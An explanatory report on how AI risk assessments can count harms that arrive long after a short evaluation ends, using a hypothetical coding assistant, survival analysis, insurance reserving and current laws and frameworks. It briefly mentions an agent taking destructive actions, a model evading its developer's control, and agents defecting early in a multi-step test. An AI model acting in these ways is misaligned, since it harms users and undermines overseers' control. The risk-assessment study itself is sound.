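# Accounting for late and long-lasting harms in AI risk assessment when evaluations are short

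## What a short evaluation can and cannot show about later harm

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under conditions that a tester controls. A risk assessment estimates the harm that the system will cause once people use it. Assessors rely on evaluations because a new system has little track record. But some of the harm takes years to appear, and an evaluation lasts only hours or weeks.

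There is no standard way to get from a test result to an estimate of later harm. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what that phrase should mean. Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, gave one a score of 9% for its risk-modelling method and asked for an explicit probability and size of harm in every risk model.

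### From capability to harm

A model that can write malicious software harms nobody until someone asks for the software, gets it past a victim's defences and does damage with it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model this process in six steps. They choose scenarios, each specifying a type of attacker, a target and a method. They break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They estimate these factors for a world without AI. They then pick benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) relevant to particular factors, and ask experts how likely a stage would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest one the model could solve. Finally, they run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the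 experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

In an invented example, twenty gangs each make five attempts a year, 100 in total. An attempt succeeds if the gang breaks in (20%), spreads through the network (50%) and extracts a ransom (10%), so one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each success does $2M of damage, the expected damage is $2M a year. If a new model raises the chance of breaking in to 40%, the expected damage doubles to $4M a year.

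An evaluation informs only a small part of that sum, the increase from 20% to 40%, and even there an expert has to translate a benchmark score into a real-world success rate. Most of the rest comes from incident records and judgement.

With a coding assistant, the chain of events leading to harm can start without an attacker. The assistant writes a flaw, a reviewer overlooks it, the company ships the program, and eventually an attacker finds the flaw and uses it. The probability of the harm is the product of the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones, and the total delay is the sum of the waits between steps. A test that ends after the first step measures only how often the assistant writes flaws.

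### Two windows, and a third quantity that is neither

The evaluation window is the time, or the number of runs, that a test of an AI system covers. Budgets and release dates tend to determine its length. The assessment window is the period whose harms a risk assessment counts, and it can extend for as long as the assessor thinks the harms matter. Deferred harm is harm that is caused by use inside the evaluation window but appears only after the window closes.

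Murray and colleagues use an assessment window of one year, although the benchmarks used in their estimates take far less time to run. They do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. This is a large limitation for anyone worried about slow harms.

The widely quoted "50% task-completion time horizon" is easy to confuse with both windows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A horizon of 16 hours describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model worked or how long anybody watched the consequences. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically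 several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, while the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software tasks. A longer horizon may well change the risk, since a more capable agent can do more damage, but it does not indicate when the damage would occur.

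### Why testers miss harm

A short evaluation can miss harm that is latent, that accumulates, that people discover late, or that is too rare to appear in the sample. Coding assistants provide examples of all four. Much of the evidence comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 302,600 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes to a program) in 6,299 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, then looked for each new issue in the project's latest version.

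Latent harm needs a later event to trigger it. In the hysteria2 project, the assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a command that runs through the operating system's shell, the program that interprets typed instructions. The command was not necessarily exploitable as it stood, but if a later change let untrusted input reach it, an attacker could insert their own instructions. A developer removed the risky setting before Liu and colleagues wrote up the case. A tester who ran the program on the day of the commit could have correctly concluded that it worked perfectly.

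Other harm is visible from the start but too small to worry about until it accumulates. The same study counted a few hundred surviving AI-introduced issues in early 2025 and more than 100,000 by February 2026. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. The growth partly reflects more people using these tools, and 89.3% of the introduced issues were "code smells", patterns that make a program harder to maintain without breaking it. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. The evidence for net accumulation is therefore much stronger for security issues than for the total.

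Some researchers worry about accumulation on a far larger scale. At a panel hosted by RAND, a US policy research organisation, Benjamin Boudreaux described the risk from AI as a set of incremental harms to institutions and human agency that worsen over time. Code checkers do not measure these harms, and it is hard to say what a two-week test of them would look like.

In late discovery, the harm may already be happening, but nobody has noticed it or traced it to its cause. For example, in the Firecrawl project, the coding agent Devin wrote a function that passes along a value it never defines, so the function fails whenever that part runs. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. The record does not show when somebody first noticed the failure, so discovery took at most 42 days. Still, an assessor who counted repairs for a month after the commit would have missed this fix.

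A short evaluation can also miss defects by chance. Liu and colleagues' checkers found correctness issues, defects that can make a program fail when it runs, in 1,650 of 302,579 commits, or about 0.55%. If commits were independent draws, someone who inspected 100 of them would have a 58% chance of seeing no such issue. The defects cluster in 665 projects, which makes a sample with no issues even more likely.

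The rarer a harmful event is, the less likely a short evaluation is to reveal it. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. If an agent did something destructive once in 10,000 runs on average, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no instances in 1,000 independent runs, yet a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100. Real runs are also not independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. METR does not report a 99% time horizon, in part because an accurate one would need many more tasks.

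More testing helps with some of these problems more than others, so it matters which one an assessor has. Testers can detect accumulating harm by watching for longer. To catch rare events they need more runs, which could all take place on the same afternoon. They can find some flaws earlier by searching harder, for example with a security audit of existing code. Latent harm is the hardest to test for, because the event that triggers it may depend on software nobody has written yet. A single flaw can also be latent, rare and hard to find. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) concludes that testing gives only limited insight into the true distribution of latent risks. That seems right, though a good test still rules some things out.

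### Risk as a set of scenarios

If a test result is not the risk, an assessor needs a definition of what is. The standard one comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

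$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

To turn the set into a picture, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The result is an exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that harm exceeds each given amount. (Kaplan and Garrick's own name for it is the risk curve.) Here is a made-up online service over one year, with scenarios that exclude one another:

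| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | 20% | $1M | 25.1% |
| Data leak | 5% | $10M | 5.1% |
| Major breach | 0.1% | $500M | 0.1% |

Plotting the last column against the losses gives a staircase. With more and finer scenarios the steps blur into a smooth curve.

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the products reduces the curve to one number, the expected loss. For this service it is $1.2M a year: $0.2M from outages, $0.5M from leaks and $0.5M from the breach. A second service that is certain to lose exactly $1.2M every year has the same expected loss, even though its owner can budget for that amount and the first owner has one chance in a thousand of a loss that might close the company.

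This is why Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". They accept that a single number is useful for ranking risks, since curves that cross have no obvious order, but they say that reducing a curve to a number involves "a great loss of information". Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, and TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* lists the expected value alongside Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition as one measure among several.

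This loss of information also affects current AI work. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for a best guess and a range, but they acknowledge that the ranges cover only uncertainty about the average, not how far individual outcomes scatter around it. Their totals are therefore likely to be too low where very large losses are not very rare, and they recommend separate models for such losses.

An analyst is rarely sure of the probabilities, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves instead of one, each with a degree of confidence attached. For the 90% curve, for example, the analyst is 90% confident that losses of a given size happen no more often than the curve shows. Kaplan and Garrick also add a scenario called "other" for whatever nobody thought of. They base its probability on the fact that no such event has occurred in all the years of experience so far. That is some evidence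 for a type of reactor with a long operating record, but very little for an AI model that has existed for a few weeks.

The definition must also specify a time period. A 5% chance of a leak over one year is a different risk from a 5% chance over ten, so an exceedance curve can't be interpreted without a stated assessment window.

### A coding assistant used for one year

In a hypothetical example, a group of companies uses a coding assistant for one year. Assessors watch for the whole year, which is a long evaluation window by current standards. Harm reaches the companies and their customers through three channels.

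| Channel | What happens | Assumed size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Immediate damage, such as outages and lost work | $10M expected, all within the year |
| B | Security flaws that the assistant writes into code at the start of the year | $50M expected in the end; delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 years |
| C | One large incident | 1% chance; if it happens, the loss follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100M and a tail index of 1.5 |

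Channel B is real, although the dollar amounts are all invented. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks, and a survey of public projects in which 12.1% of AI-attributed Python files contained at least one detectable weakness. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), the average severity of vulnerabilities introduced by AI settled at 7.3 to 7.5 on a standard ten-point scale, about the same as for those introduced by humans.

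The four-year mean also has a basis in data. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Their university's announcement (TU Darmstadt, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*) gives an average of four years before somebody finds and fixes a vulnerability, with about two years for Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) reports a median of 4.18 years for three encryption libraries and treats it as a lower bound because the data exclude undiscovered flaws. Delays may also be getting longer. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) found in *Open Source, Open Threats?* that the average lifespan of reported vulnerabilities rose by 85% between 2017 and January 2025.

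None of this measures exactly what channel B requires. These lifetimes end with a fix, whereas harm begins when an attacker uses the flaw, which can happen before the fix or afterwards on machines that nobody has updated. The older studies also describe code written before AI assistants were common. Most of the AI-introduced issues that Liu and colleagues tracked disappeared quickly, and only 21.3% of those less than three months old remained. But most of those issues were code smells, which a routine tidy-up can remove, while the lifetime studies contain only flaws serious enough for somebody to report. Four years is a reasonable figure for flaws that serious, but a poor one for everything a code checker flags.

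The exponential distribution is a simplification. It implies that a flaw that has caused no harm so far is as likely to cause harm next month as it was in its first month. Real flaws may become easier or harder to exploit with age.

Channel C uses a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a given loss falls slowly as the loss grows. The tail index sets the rate of decline. With an index of 1.5, starting from the $100M minimum, each doubling of the loss makes an incident about 2.8 times less likely to exceed it. A lower index would make very large losses more likely.

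Suppose the companies will release the assistant more widely only if expected harm is below $30M and the chance of a loss above $1bn is below 1 in 10,000. Both limits are illustrative, but limits on the frequency of severe events exist in other fields. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

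Unlike the aviation rule, which uses flight hours, the two release rules specify no unit of exposure. Channel A's harm ends within the year, but most of channel B's occurs after the assessors have stopped monitoring. Whether that later harm counts towards the $30M depends on the assessment window, which nobody has chosen yet.

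## Choosing the period and the kinds of harm to count

Whether the coding assistant stays under its $30M limit on expected harm depends on how long the assessors keep counting. Immediate damage (channel A) contributes $10M. The one large incident (channel C) contributes $3M, a 1% chance of a loss that averages $300M, assuming it can happen only during the year of use. The security flaws (channel B) cost $50M in the end. With exponential delays averaging four years, the part of that cost that has arrived after *t* years, in millions of dollars, is

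$$B(t) = 50\left(1 - e^{-t/4}\right)$$

| Assessment window | Channel B | All channels | Below $30M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $11.1M | $24.1M | Yes |
| 2 years | $19.7M | $32.7M | No |
| 5 years | $35.7M | $48.7M | No |
| No limit | $50M | $63M | No |

The assistant is the same in every row. The total crosses $30M after about 20 months, so an assessor who chooses the window after seeing these figures can also choose the result. Fixing the window first, and giving a reason for it other than the length of the test, is much safer.

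### A timeline for each harm

An assessor can start by giving each harm four dates. The cause is the use of the system that leads to the harm. Onset is when somebody is first worse off. Discovery is when somebody notices the harm and connects it with the system. The end is when the damage stops or someone repairs it, though some damage never ends. Most of these dates will be rough ranges, which is fine. The assessor then marks the assessment window on each timeline and lists everything that falls outside it.

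Here is what that might look like for the coding assistant with a one-year window. The last row lists a harm that the three channels leave out.

| Harm | Cause | Onset | Discovery | End | Outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A faulty change goes live | Within hours | Usually the same day | Service returns | Almost nothing |
| Security flaw | The assistant writes the flaw | An attacker uses it, on average four years later | Possibly months after the attack | Victims recover, if they can | About 78% of expected harm |
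| Large incident | The assistant takes a destructive action | Within the year | Within days | Lawsuits and repairs may last years | Any costs after month 12 |
| Programmers lose the skill to review code | A year of relying on the assistant | Gradual, with no clear date | Perhaps when the assistant is unavailable | Retraining, if anyone pays for it | Most of it, and nobody has put a price on it |

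Many harms begin inside the window and continue after it ends. If a thief steals customer records in month 11, the customers may deal with fraud for years. The assessor can count the whole loss because it began inside the window, or only the part that fell before month 12. Either convention works, but assessors who use different ones will get different totals from the same facts.

A less obvious choice is whether to count harm by cause or by arrival. A count by cause includes all harm that results from this year's use, whenever it happens, while a count by arrival includes all harm that happens this year, whenever its cause occurred. Suppose the companies keep the assistant for many years, and it writes another $50M worth of flaws at the start of each one. Channel B then costs $50M every year if counted by cause. If counted by arrival, it costs $11.1M in the first year, $19.7M in the second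 and $35.7M in the fifth, and keeps rising towards $50M. An annual count by arrival therefore understates the harm from any new system. It also attributes harm from the system's mistakes to a later, possibly much better version.

For a release decision, counting harms by when they are caused seems clearly right, since the companies are deciding whether to start the use that causes them. Counting harms by when they occur is better for budgeting, or for deciding how many people to hire to deal with break-ins next year.

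### Where existing rules draw the boundary

*California SB 53* (2025), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish information about catastrophic risk. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

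This definition contains no time limit. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed 60 people over three years, all 60 deaths could count, because they would arise from one incident. But the law does not add up harm from separate incidents, so unrelated break-ins at ten thousand companies would not qualify, even if each cost $200,000 and the total reached $2bn. The law does not define how far a "single incident" extends, so a self-spreading program that hit the same ten thousand companies might count as one.

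MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of the bill that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. A year of AI-run fraud fits "course of conduct" far more easily than "incident". The final text has a lower victim threshold than the draft but is narrower on slow harm.

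New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and single-incident test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that contains them in March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. This prevents some double counting, but it also removes one of the few early signs of deferred harm measured in dollars, because a share price reflects the losses investors expect in later years.

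Both laws handle harms that are discovered late better than harms that accumulate. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident, a category that includes harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that the incident happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it did. Neither deadline runs from the date of the cause, so a harm that nobody notices for two years still has to be reported.

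Harm through Channel B would probably fall outside both laws, however large it was. In this channel, the assistant writes a flaw into code and a human attacker exploits it years later. Writing bad code is not on the list of three acts, so even a $2bn breach would be hard to include.

OpenAI has two frameworks with different boundaries. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* resembles the state laws in that the severe risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1bn of property losses from a single incident. The older Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities the company tracks most closely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability. Two of them matter for slow harm, namely that the risk must be "measurable" and that it must be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities,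 cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under this framework, and deals with persuasion elsewhere.

Because of the "or" in that last criterion, slow harm can still qualify if nobody can undo it. Harm that is both slow and reversible is excluded, presumably because the company expects to have time to react, but it can react only if somebody notices the harm. A security flaw written by the assistant is easy to repair before anyone exploits it, but once an attacker has copied a million medical records, a patch can't undo the theft. Whether the harm is "irremediable" therefore depends on which point in the timeline the assessor considers.

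| Deferred harm | Meets the single-incident test in California and New York? | Meets OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| One release of a pathogen kills 60 people over three years | Yes | Yes |
| Thousands of unrelated break-ins through AI-written flaws cost $2bn in total | No | Not while the flaws can be patched; yes for data already stolen |
| Programmers gradually lose the skill to review code | No | No, at least while retraining would still work |

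In August 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model can advance to the next one. These reviews can stop a model that behaves badly in testing. But the last one happens before wide release, so it can account for harm that appears four years later only if someone has estimated it in advance. Monitoring continues after release and could catch some of this harm.

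The European Union's AI Act has the broadest boundary of the group. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it doesn't set a dollar threshold or require the harm to come from a single incident. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines provide a specific method for calculating risk. A slow harm can therefore count under this definition, but a company can also choose a calculation that leaves it out.

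### Why anyone would want a narrow boundary

It is tempting to read the single-incident test as an oversight, but there are decent reasons for it.

One difficulty is attributing late harm to a model. By the time an attacker uses a four-year-old flaw, other programmers have edited the code around it, the company may have ignored several security updates, and the attacker has freely chosen to commit a crime. New York's law expressly allows a developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible. California excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed. These arguments become easier to make as the chain of events gets longer, and a court would have to guess more.

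Measurement is another problem. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a résumé-scoring tool. Finding out whether it causes broader harm to society would mean tracing its effects far downstream, which small and medium-sized companies would struggle to afford. A threshold is not much use if no test can show that a model has crossed it, and OpenAI's "measurable" criterion avoids this difficulty.

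A reporting rule is also easier to enforce for incidents than for trends. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1M for a large developer's first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3M for each later one. Officials can check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours of learning about it. They can't easily do that for a trend, because a trend has no date from which to count the 72 hours.

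These are good reasons for a narrow *legal* boundary, and enforcement is probably the best of them, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving a harm out of a risk assessment. Take attribution, for example: a court needs to know whether a particular model caused a particular breach, while an assessor only needs to know how many more breaches there will be with the assistant than without it. Similarly, epidemiologists can estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes in a country without knowing which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy.

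If assessors leave out a harm because they cannot measure it, it counts as zero in the total, a value almost nobody believes. Leaving it out also gives developers little reason to pay for better measurements. An entry such as "loss of reviewing skill: not estimated, probably largest after year three" is crude, but it shows reviewers what is missing.

An assessor may need two boundaries. The legal one determines which duties apply. The other determines what to consider in the release decision, and it can be as broad as the companies' own concern about the consequences. It is a mistake to treat everything outside the $1bn single-incident definition as acceptable, because legislators wrote that definition to trigger reports.

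### Harm per interaction, or harm per year

Even after an assessor has chosen the harms and the period, the probability of harm can be tiny or close to one, depending on what counts as one event.

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show how a probability can be ambiguous. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it will rain at some point on 40% of days like this one, or that the forecaster expects rain during 40% of the day, which makes some rain by the evening almost certain. Estimates of harm from AI have the same ambiguity. The chance that one interaction with a system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates across users and over time.

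If each interaction causes harm with probability *p*, and the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* interactions is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A system that causes harm once in 10 million interactions has a risk of 0.00001% per interaction. A person who uses it 1,000 times a year faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. If the system handles 20 million interactions a year, its developer faces about an 86% chance of at least one harm in that year. All three figures are correct, but a company could make the system look safer by reporting only the first.

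The chance of harm in a given year depends heavily on the assumption that harms are independent. Suppose instead that the system causes harm in bursts of 100, because a single fault affects many users at once. The expected number of harms is still two a year, but bursts occur only once every 50 years on average, so the chance of any harm in a given year falls from 86% to about 2%. The average damage is the same but concentrated in rare bad years, and a person who saw only the 2% figure would think the system far safer.

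Some harms are missed by asking how likely a harmful event is, whichever event the assessor chooses. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health slightly. No single post causes anything a doctor would call an injury, so the probability of serious harm per post is roughly zero, and multiplying it by the number of posts still gives roughly zero. The relevant measure is the total effect on each person over a year.

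Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", where a provider picks whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower risk class. The AI Act leaves some room for this because providers partly assess their own systems. A provider could also collect very little data and treat a harm it has never observed as having zero probability. To guard against risk hacking, Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This takes little extra work, since most of the effort goes into estimating *p* and *n*, and the rest is arithmetic.

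The paper also argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors judge how bad a harm would be before they consider how likely it is. This keeps them from dismissing a terrible harm because multiplying its severity by a low probability gives a small number. The approach can still miss harms that accumulate. If assessors judge severity one interaction at a time, the social media harm fails the severity screen and they never consider the total.

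The coding assistant's second release rule has this problem. It requires the chance of a loss above $1bn to be below 1 in 10,000, but it also needs to specify whose losses count and over how much use. Suppose the limit applies to one group of companies for one year, and 50 such groups each use the assistant at just under the limit. If their losses are independent, the chance that at least one group suffers such a loss that year is about 1 in 200. If every group uses the assistant for ten years, the chance is close to 1 in 20.

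### What a five-year window captures

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks over a common period is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk over the next five years, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future in which they add pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

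MIT's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, all 24 risks remained above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

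"Catastrophe" here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in damage, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The death threshold is 20,000 times the one in California's law, and the financial threshold is 100 times as high. The study's scope is much wider in other ways. It covers ten kinds of harm, including privacy, unequal treatment and environmental damage, and the published definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

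This last difference may explain some of the high numbers. Some experts may have added up losses over the period, while others imagined a single disaster. A steady loss of $21bn a year would pass $100bn within five years. In pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues had set the financial threshold at $10bn, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that experts may have had different paths to catastrophe in mind, and that $100bn of damage, a million deaths and an authoritarian takeover may not be equally bad. So the 10% figures mix several kinds of event. Adding them together would also be a mistake, because the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens.

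The time unit of a risk estimate matters. If the danger is constant, a 10% risk over five years is about 2.1% a year. A reader who mistook the 10% for a yearly figure would calculate a 41% risk over five years.

The probabilities may also be too high. The panelists were AI risk specialists without a track record in forecasting, some of whom had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own area. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though for a far worse catastrophe, defined as at least around 800 million deaths.

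Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise. The period is short enough for experts to draw on trends they can already see, but long enough to include a sudden jump in what AI can do. That is a sensible reason for a survey, but it concerns what experts can predict rather than when the harm occurs.

In the coding assistant example, a five-year window captures 71% of the harm from flaws written on the first day. If the assistant writes flaws at a steady rate throughout the five years, the window captures only 43% of the harm, because flaws from the later years have had little time to cause any. The total omits the other 57%, even though it results from decisions made within the window.

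The five-year ranking may understate the harm from gradual social change even more, because part of that harm comes later and experts may also find it harder to imagine. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts can picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic threshold more easily than a slow economic shift. Yet the panel still put inequality and unemployment at 11% with safeguards in place, which suggests that it did not ignore slow harm.

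### When to stop counting

One rule is to make the assessment period long enough to include the peak harm. This makes sense for a nuclear waste store like the one planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Engineers can estimate when the yearly dose to people nearby would be highest by modelling how quickly the containers corrode and how groundwater carries radioactive material towards them. A shorter period would include the safe early years, while the containers are intact, but leave out the years with the highest doses.

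Checking the peak year is enough if the limit applies to the dose in any one year, because if the worst year is acceptable, all the others are too. The peak is a poor guide if the limit applies to total harm. Channel B does damage fastest at the start, at a rate of $12.5M a year, and the rate falls from then on. An assessment that ended at the peak would end on the first day and miss almost all of the $50M in damage.

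Nobody can calculate a peak for most AI harms. Corrosion and groundwater follow physical laws that will be the same in a thousand years, but when harm from AI-written code peaks depends on how many companies adopt the assistant, how long they keep old programs running, whether defenders' ability to find flaws improves faster than attackers', and when a new model replaces the old one. Several of these depend on decisions people haven't made yet, and they will make some of those decisions in response to the assessment itself.

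A more practical rule is to extend the window until later harm could no longer change the decision. With a limit of $30M, the assistant has failed after 20 months. Later harm can only add to the total, so the assessors don't need to choose between a five-year and a ten-year window.

It is harder to establish that a system passes than that it fails. If the limit were $60M, the assistant would be under it after ten years, at $58.9M, but over it a little more than a year later. To justify a pass, the assessors need an upper bound on the harm that arrives after they stop counting. In the example, that bound is $4.1M after year ten, which they know only because the delay distribution is assumed. In practice they would have to estimate the distribution from incomplete data, and for harms such as the loss of reviewing skill they may have no bound at all.

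In that case the assessors can honestly claim only that the assistant passes for the listed harms up to a stated year. They do not know about other harms or later years. Reporting the total for several windows shows readers whether it is levelling off or still climbing when the count stops. Some assessors will also want to give distant years less weight. A cut-off date already does this in a rather extreme way, since a dollar lost the day before it counts in full but one lost the day after is ignored.

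## Estimating harm that arrives after the window closes

To bound the harm that arrives after they stop counting, assessors need a delay distribution, which describes how likely different lengths of time are between a cause and its harm. They usually have to estimate it before most of the harms have arrived.

### Unfinished delays

Suppose an assistant writes code with 100 security flaws on the same day, and a team follows each flaw for a year. Attackers use 22 of the flaws, after an average of 0.48 years. For the other 78, the team knows only that the delay is longer than a year. These 78 delays are right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened.

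If the team leaves out the 78 unfinished cases, the average delay appears to be under six months. If it counts each of them as a delay of exactly one year, the average is still only 0.89 years. A better method is to add up the time that all the flaws spent at risk, which is 10.6 flaw-years for the 22 used flaws and 78 for the rest, or 88.6 in total. Twenty-two attacks in 88.6 flaw-years is about 0.25 attacks per flaw-year, so the average delay is about four years if that rate stays constant.

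That rate of 0.25 is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that harm occurs now, given that it has not yet occurred. The survival function *S(t)* is the probability that a flaw has caused no harm by time *t*. The probability that it has caused harm by then is

$$F(t) = 1 - S(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

where *h(u)* is the hazard rate at time *u*. With a constant hazard of 0.25 a year, *F* is 22.1% after one year and 63.2% after four. The first figure is below 25% because attackers keep using up flaws during the year, leaving fewer at risk.

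For a process that moves in steps, the hazard is the chance of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones.

### Time to failure in agent tests

AI researchers have started to apply survival analysis to agents, though over minutes rather than years. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting for two at the end. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight language models, varying the character the agent played, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. If an agent never took the early marshmallow, they treated its run as right-censored at step 20.

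Agents took the early reward 17.6% of the time. This figure seems to be an average over the experimental conditions, since the 14,025 early claims are 16.6% of all runs. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and must have averaged about 0.7% over the other 19 to reach 17.6% by the end. An agent that had not yet taken the reward was therefore roughly nine times as likely to take it at the first step as at a typical later one.

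The models also failed at different times. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505 had an early peak and then a second rise in the last six steps. The grouping is a bit loose, and the paper puts Qwen3-235B in the flat group in one place and the early-peak group in another.

A final score doesn't show when an agent fails. Suppose two agents each fail in 20% of runs, one always at the first step and the other only after step 14. They get the same score on the full test, but on a ten-step test the first still fails 20% of the time and the second never fails. They also need different remedies, since a check on the first action would catch every failure of the first agent, while the second might need shorter sessions.

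The hazard also depended heavily on the instructions. At a given step, an agent told to play a child had 8.65 times the odds of taking the early reward as an agent told to play an adult. A hazard measured under one set of prompts may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Bogdanov and colleagues warn that their game is not a proxy for real deployment, and the models they tested are old by current standards. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied similar methods to 36,951 turns of adversarial conversation with nine models, again treating whether a conversation fails separately from when it fails. Neither study measures harm that takes months to appear, but a tester can copy the approach with little effort by recording the step at which each run fails and which runs end without failure.

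### How insurers estimate claims that nobody has reported

The team in the flaw example had a list of all 100 flaws, but an assessor of a real coding assistant sees only the break-ins that have already happened, not the flaws that could lead to later ones. Insurers have long had this problem, because some claims arrive much later than the accidents that caused them. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010) explains that an insurer may not know the final cost of some events for years, possibly decades, yet must publish accounts regularly. By the 1960s, New York law required insurers to set money aside for losses that had already occurred, including those nobody had reported yet.

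Friedland describes how an insurer whose estimate is too low can believe its policies are cheap to provide, cut its prices, win more customers and take on more claims that it can't pay. A company that releases an AI system more widely because the first year looked safe could make a similar mistake.

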